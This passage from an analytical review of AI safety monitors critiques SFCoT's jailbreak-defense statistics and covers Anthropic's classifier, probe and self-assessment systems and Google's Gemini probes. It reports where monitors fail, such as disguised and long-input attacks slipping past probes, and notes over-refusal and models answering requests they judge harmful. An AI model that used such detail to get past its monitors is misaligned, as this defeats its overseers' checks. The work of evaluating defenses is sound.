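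The prompts may be less independent than this calculation requires. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the collection for models that handle images. They tried 89,940 jailbreak prompts on eight older language models, kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models, and paired each with four types of image to make 20,000 text-based cases. Pan and colleagues drew from these cases, but Qwen3-8B reads only text, so for that model they contain only 5,000 different prompts. Many of those share a template, and a monitor that recognises a template could stop every prompt that uses it.

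If the 195 prompts came from 39 templates with five prompts each, and outcomes within a template had a correlation of 0.3, the test would be about as informative as one with 89 independent prompts. SFCoT's interval would widen from 8–18% to about 7–21%, which is still far below the unmonitored rate.

The smaller differences are less certain. Rewriting prevented only three more harmful outputs than stopping did. Even if those three prompts were the only ones where the outcomes differed, all three would favor the same method by chance a quarter of the time. Rewriting also seems unlikely to be safer than stopping, because ending generation prevents the model from writing anything else.

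The paraphrase check prevented 12 more harmful outputs. If it made 12 outputs safe and none harmful, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If it made 26 safe and 14 harmful, the 95% interval for the difference would include zero. Publishing the result for each prompt would show which case is closer to the truth.

Without the paraphrase check, SFCoT reduced harmful outputs from 115 to 36. The basic score and the stop rule therefore account for 79 of the 91 prevented outputs, or 87%. Pan and colleagues don't report when the stops happened. If most came at the first step, a filter on the prompt might have prevented nearly as many harmful outputs.

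### Tuning and judging

Pan and colleagues describe the 195 prompts as samples "for rapid validation and debugging", and they don't mention a separate set for the final test. If they adjusted the system on these prompts, 12.31% probably underestimates the rate on new prompts.

Ordinary tuning could explain only a small part of the drop. Suppose the researchers tried ten versions, each with a true attack success rate of 16%. If the errors were independent, the best version would score about 12% on average through luck. That difference is four points, while the reported reduction is nearly 47. Adding words from the test prompts to the list of sensitive words could have a larger effect, because the lexical score would then flag those particular prompts.

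The paper also doesn't identify the judge that labelled outputs as harmful. If the judge resembled SFCoT's semantic scorer, it would miss some of the same harmful content as the monitor. But judge errors could explain the whole drop only if the judge caught most of the harmful outputs from the unmonitored model and missed most of those from the monitored one.

Some of the prompts may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another jailbreak study had listed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If the 195 prompts include similar cases, part of SFCoT's reduction is over-refusal. Checking this would require reading the prompts.

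### The cost to ordinary answers

SFCoT lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on all three tests of general ability:

| Test | Without SFCoT | With SFCoT | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 76.89% | 69.84% | 31% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.84% | 82.67% | 71% |
| MBPP (programming) | 69.80% | 63.28% | 22% |
| Average | 78.84% | 71.93% | 33% |

Pan and colleagues correctly summarise this as preserving 91.2% of the model's performance, but that figure makes a large loss look small. On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers rose from about 10% to 17%.

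The SFCoT paper suggests that some test questions contain safety risks, which SFCoT rewrites or filters. This might explain some of the accuracy lost on MMLU, which covers subjects such as medicine and law. It doesn't explain the slightly larger loss on GSM8K well, because those questions are about things like shopping and travel times. SFCoT may be interrupting harmless reasoning, in which case it made correct answers wrong on at least 7% of these school mathematics questions. SafeThink, by comparison, lowered one model's accuracy on MathVista by only 0.2 points.

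Different test conditions could also explain part of the loss, since Pan and colleagues don't describe the settings behind the unmonitored scores. Running both versions with the same settings and counting how often SFCoT intervened on each test would separate these explanations.

Even with this loss, SFCoT did much better than refusing at random. A system that refused at random would have to refuse 79% of all requests to get the attack success rate down to 12.31%, which would reduce the average benchmark score to about 16%. SFCoT kept the score at 72%, so it clearly distinguishes these jailbreaks from ordinary test questions. That distinction is easy, however, and the paper has no test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, where a list of sensitive words would be most likely to cause false alarms.

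Rewriting grey-zone steps may matter more for the quality of replies than for safety. A language model rated SFCoT's outputs 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness and naturalness, compared with 2.1 when the system cut those steps off instead. But a reply that breaks off partway is a weak baseline, and a short refusal with an explanation would be a fairer comparison.

### A weak filter and no safety prompt

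The answer filter reduced harmful outputs from 115 to 88, so it seems to have caught only 27, or 23%. Pan and colleagues describe it as a common safety classifier but don't name it or give its threshold or false alarm rate. A filter would need to catch 79% of the harmful outputs to match SFCoT. SentGuard, the sentence-by-sentence guard described earlier, caught 90.5% of unsafe responses in its own tests, although jailbreak outputs could be harder to classify. A stronger filter might therefore match SFCoT without checking the reasoning.

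The lack of a safety prompt is the most serious gap. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on against six types of jailbreak. They gave it a system prompt describing it as a safe and helpful assistant that should refuse harmful requests. The rate of unsafe responses fell from 58.1% to 10.4% on HarmBench and from 48.0% to 9.2% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

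The HarmBench result is very close to SFCoT's, but the two studies used different prompts and possibly different judges, so this doesn't show that the methods are equally effective. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as an alternative that described safe responses as the model's task left 29.3% of responses unsafe on HarmBench. Adding example conversations to the better prompt made this model less safe. A fair test would choose the prompt on separate data, then run it on the same requests as SFCoT.

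Pan and colleagues also don't compare SFCoT with an always-on version, a random trigger or another method that uses the same amount of computation. Such tests are feasible, since *SafeSwitch* (2025) compares a gated method for making models refuse with a safety prompt and an always-on version. Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal for SafeCompass on OR-Bench. The post *steering models by editing their chain of thought* reports that inserting steering text at random generally worked better than the other approaches it tested, so a random trigger is a serious baseline.

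SFCoT could use a lot of extra computation, although the paper calls it efficient. If 23.08% of steps really entered the paraphrase check, and each produced five paraphrases as long as the original step, the paraphrases alone would contain about 15% more text than the original trace. The paper gives no response times or token counts.

### Which runs would settle it

The data indicate that SFCoT as a whole prevented many harmful outputs on these 195 prompts but made ordinary answers noticeably worse. They don't show whether preventing those outputs required reading the reasoning, or whether rewriting made the model safer.

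The most useful next test would keep all of SFCoT's settings fixed and use new prompts built from different templates. It would compare five versions of Qwen3-8B: unmonitored, with a safety prompt, with a strong answer filter, with SFCoT's scorer reading only the user's request, and with the full system. The judge should be independent of SFCoT's scorers, and people should check a sample of its labels for each version. All five versions should also be tested on harmless but borderline requests, with the thresholds set to make over-refusal as similar as possible across versions.

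If the full system clearly beat the other four, comparing it with the random-trigger and compute-matched versions described in the previous section would help show why.

Comparing SFCoT with the safety prompt requires a larger test, because the difference could be small. If the two systems got different results on 15% of prompts, a test with 195 prompts would measure the difference to within about 5.4 percentage points. Measuring it to within three points would take about 640 prompts.

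## What monitors in production report

AI companies usually publish how often their monitors flag something, or how often a monitor agrees with another classifier. Neither figure measures how much harm the monitor prevented. The most detailed accounts from 2026 come from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their figures cover prompts, answers and whole conversations rather than unfinished reasoning.

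### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a constitution, a written description of what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version added 23% to compute costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The researchers then changed the design in three steps, mainly to protect against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

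An answer can look harmless when it is classified without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It checks the prompt first, then each new batch of tokens as the model generates them. This used 50% more compute than their rebuilt version of the older design. They describe an exchange as a user's request and the model's response, and give no separate results for reasoning traces.

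Two-stage screening brought the cost down. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a classifier three times as expensive. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the main advantage, which is that the small classifier can raise more false alarms without frustrating users, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. (OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its small classifier looks for sensitive topics rather than jailbreaks.)

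The last step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which passes on about 5.5% of traffic. If the stronger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the formula from the section on activations gives:

two classifiers: 1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43

probe and classifier: almost 0 + 5.5% × 1 = 0.055

That is about an eightfold reduction in compute, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Earlier, two-stage screening used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but part of that saving came from updating the stronger classifier, which used three times less on its own.

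The probe reads activations from every layer of the main model. In training, its score at each token is an average over the last 16 tokens, so a single odd token can't trigger it. In use, it keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

Training also has to deal with the fact that each label covers a whole exchange, although a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. If *zₜ* is the averaged score at token *t*, before σ turns it into a probability, the penalty at that token gets this weight:

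*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ*) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens)

If the probe scores three tokens −3, −2 and 2, the last token gets about 98% of the weight. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily penalises it for a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two scores:

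final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as the stronger classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, probably because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the combination's weights on the test set, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

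### What a 0.05% flag rate means

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system as a shadow deployment on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that it scored real requests but its decisions didn't affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of 100,000 queries, the probe would forward about 5,500 and the system would refuse 50.

The table compares all four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The 95% intervals are not from the paper and are based on a Poisson distribution for each count, the usual model for rare independent events.

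| Design | Model protected | Relative compute | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
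| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the rebuilt version of the older design. This comparison is fairer than the one in the paper's summary of its results, which uses the 0.38% refused by the 2025 version and gives a fall of 87%. But the final system refused more traffic than either of the two designs before it. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. If the rebuilt version added 23% to compute, as the original did, the final system would add about 0.8%.

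Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are probably much rarer than one in 2,000, so most of the flags are probably false positives. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed.

### Red-team results based on a few events

Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by paying people to attack each system. The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older design, but this comparison is based on two vulnerabilities for one design and 13 for the other. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. For the final system, that probability is about 15%. Confirming a difference as large as the one between the first two designs would take roughly 2.2 million queries per design.

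Pooling the three newer designs gives somewhat better evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favour about 4% of the time. That estimate is optimistic because it treats queries as independent, and one person may send thousands of related ones.

The tests also used different models. The older design protected Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Opus 4, and the last protected Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little, because earlier research found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier. For the last two designs, they also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave attackers sample questions with grading guides. The guides improved the attackers' submissions, so those two designs may have faced a harder test.

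Fewer attacks worked on all eight questions. Attackers found four such attacks on the older design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one on the exchange classifier after 100 hours. Attackers in the bounty programme found none on the last two designs, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system. However, experts outside the programme found some against the two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

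Automated attackers may now test classifiers better than people do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared an automated system with human submissions to bounty programmes, using eight questions and three generations of the company's biological weapons classifiers. The system matched the best human submission in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months. A low count of successful human attacks therefore partly reflects the attackers' own limits.

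### Self-assessment after the answer

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's self-assessment system, which adds a short instruction after each response asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. Because the assessment runs after the response, it can't stop or redirect the reasoning that produced that response.

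This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the post, reports that the added compute is below 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. For example, if the stronger classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful conversations and self-assessment flags 78% of those 80, self-assessment catches about 62, plus up to 20 that the stronger classifier missed. Its true detection rate could then be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

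The lower end seems more likely. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to write these assessments from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited its blind spots. Detection barely fell when the researchers removed all examples of fraud or cyberattacks from the training data, which is some evidence that Claude learned more than a fixed list of harms. Detection also improved with model size, rising from about 16% to 96% across four sizes at the same false alarm rate.

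凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks in real time would have reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%. This is the closest figure to a measure of prevention. Attackers who see a block can reword the attack and try again, so a monitor can agree well with another classifier on ordinary traffic and still be poor at stopping attacks.

Anthropic uses self-assessment to find suspicious accounts. Each night, the system groups flags by organisation and passes accounts with several high-priority flags to human reviewers. Requiring several flags also reduces false alarms. If a harmless account has 20 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, it would get three or more flags on about one day in 1,000. Independence is unrealistic for someone like a security researcher, whose harmless conversations may all look dangerous, so reviewers still have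 to consider context.

In one case, self-assessment found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Finding the account may have prevented further harm, but self-assessment flagged the conversations only after Claude had responded.

Misuse spread over many requests is harder to find when the developer doesn't keep a customer's conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a public beta that looks for it in such cases while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

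### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the activations from the user's input, not the reasoning or the answer, so they are a form of prompt screening. The findings informed the probes that Google put into production.

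Cyberattacks are hard to detect because harmful requests resemble ordinary security work and inputs can be up to about a million tokens long. A linear probe that averages its score over the whole input missed 99% of attacks placed in long inputs. Anthropic's earlier probe study also found this weakness in averaging. The researchers' preferred probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

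The table shows error rates for that probe, the simple linear probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify each request.

| Test data | Linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
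| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automatically disguised attacks missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The preferred probe's overall error of 2.64% looks low mainly because Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing thresholds and comparing methods. That weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but a probe with a small overall error can still miss more than 40% of disguised attacks. They state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

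The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier, so Kramár and colleagues also tried combining the two. Their system accepts requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower error than either method alone, although the confidence intervals overlap.

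Google's Gemini probe can flag a request by itself when its confidence is very high, whereas Anthropic's probe can only pass the request to a second classifier. Google's design avoids a call to the language model in those cases, but no later check corrects a confident false alarm.

These are results on labelled test sets. They don't show how often the deployed probes flag real traffic, or how often Gemini would have refused the flagged requests anyway.

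### From a flag to prevented harm

A monitor detects a harmful request when it flags it, and blocks a harmful output when it stops an answer that the model would otherwise have given. It prevents harm only if the user then fails to get what they wanted and would have used it. As a rough calculation:

harm prevented = harmful requests × share detected × share the model would have answered × share of blocks that hold × share that would have led to harm

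Suppose 1,000 users each send a harmful request and the monitor flags 900 of them. If the model would have answered 40% of the flagged requests, the monitor blocks 360 harmful answers. If 30% of those 360 users get an answer anyway by rewording the request or using another model, 252 do not, and only some of those 252 would have caused harm. The number of flags is therefore a poor estimate of the harm prevented, even with no false alarms.

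*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that models often answer requests they themselves identify as harmful. Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large did so more than half the time.

A block can also stop legitimate work. Anthropic expects its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 to block some cybersecurity tasks that professionals do every day, because it can't yet tell who has permission to do them. Counting every block as a prevented attack would therefore overstate the benefit.

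An attack that gets past a monitor may also make the model less accurate, and so be less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that evaded the older classifiers. Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

Users may not know that a safeguard has acted. When Fable 5 flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, it visibly falls back to another model. In June 2026, Anthropic also planned hidden interventions, including steering vectors, to limit the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and criticises the lack of disclosure. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic then reversed the plan. Hidden interventions would make false alarms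 harder to count, because users can't report mistakes by a safeguard they don't know about.

All of these rates also depend on the monitor running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. If the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had flagged these exchanges at its usual rate, it would have raised about 66,500 flags. However, contractors' requests may differ from customers', and it is unknown how many of those flags would have been correct.

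Evidence about actual harm mostly comes from investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical. The cases show that people try to use Claude for serious harm, but they can't be used to estimate what share of attempts the safeguards stop.

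### What a staged or randomised rollout could measure

A company could learn much more by releasing a new monitor to all its accounts in stages, in random order. It would compare accounts with and without the new monitor over the same period, so a new model or a news story would affect both groups. For the most dangerous requests, accounts still waiting for the monitor should keep the existing safeguards, since turning them off would be reckless.

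The company should randomise whole accounts or organisations. If it randomised each request instead, a user whose first attempt was blocked would have a good chance of getting through on the next, and the test would not measure how people respond to repeated blocks.

A company could test whether reading the reasoning helps by giving one group of users a monitor that reads only the prompt and another group a monitor that also reads the reasoning, with thresholds set to produce the same false alarm rate. It could measure how many harmful answers reach users, how many harmless requests are refused, how often users try again after a block, and how much delay each monitor adds. Running both monitors silently in both groups would also show which requests they disagree about.

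The main difficulty is that harm is rare. Suppose harmful answers reach users in one conversation in 100,000, and a new monitor halves that rate. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 4.7 million conversations in each group, and more if a few accounts produced most of the harm. Large AI companies have enough traffic, but people can't label that much of it. If they labelled 10,000 random conversations and found no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 in 100,000.

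Labelling every conversation that any monitor flags, plus a random sample of the rest, would use people's time better. It would still miss harms that no monitor detects, so the company could also assign professional attackers to the two groups at random, without telling them which monitor they face. Both groups would attack the same model with the same questions and rewards, which would remove the main problems with the comparisons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

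The company would have to repeat the test as attackers learn. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic acknowledged that the effectiveness of its protections may change as attackers and defenders adapt. A two-week rollout might measure how well a monitor works before attackers have studied the monitor. Even a long rollout would mostly measure how many harmful answers users receive, because the company usually can't see what people do with an answer or whether they found the same information elsewhere.
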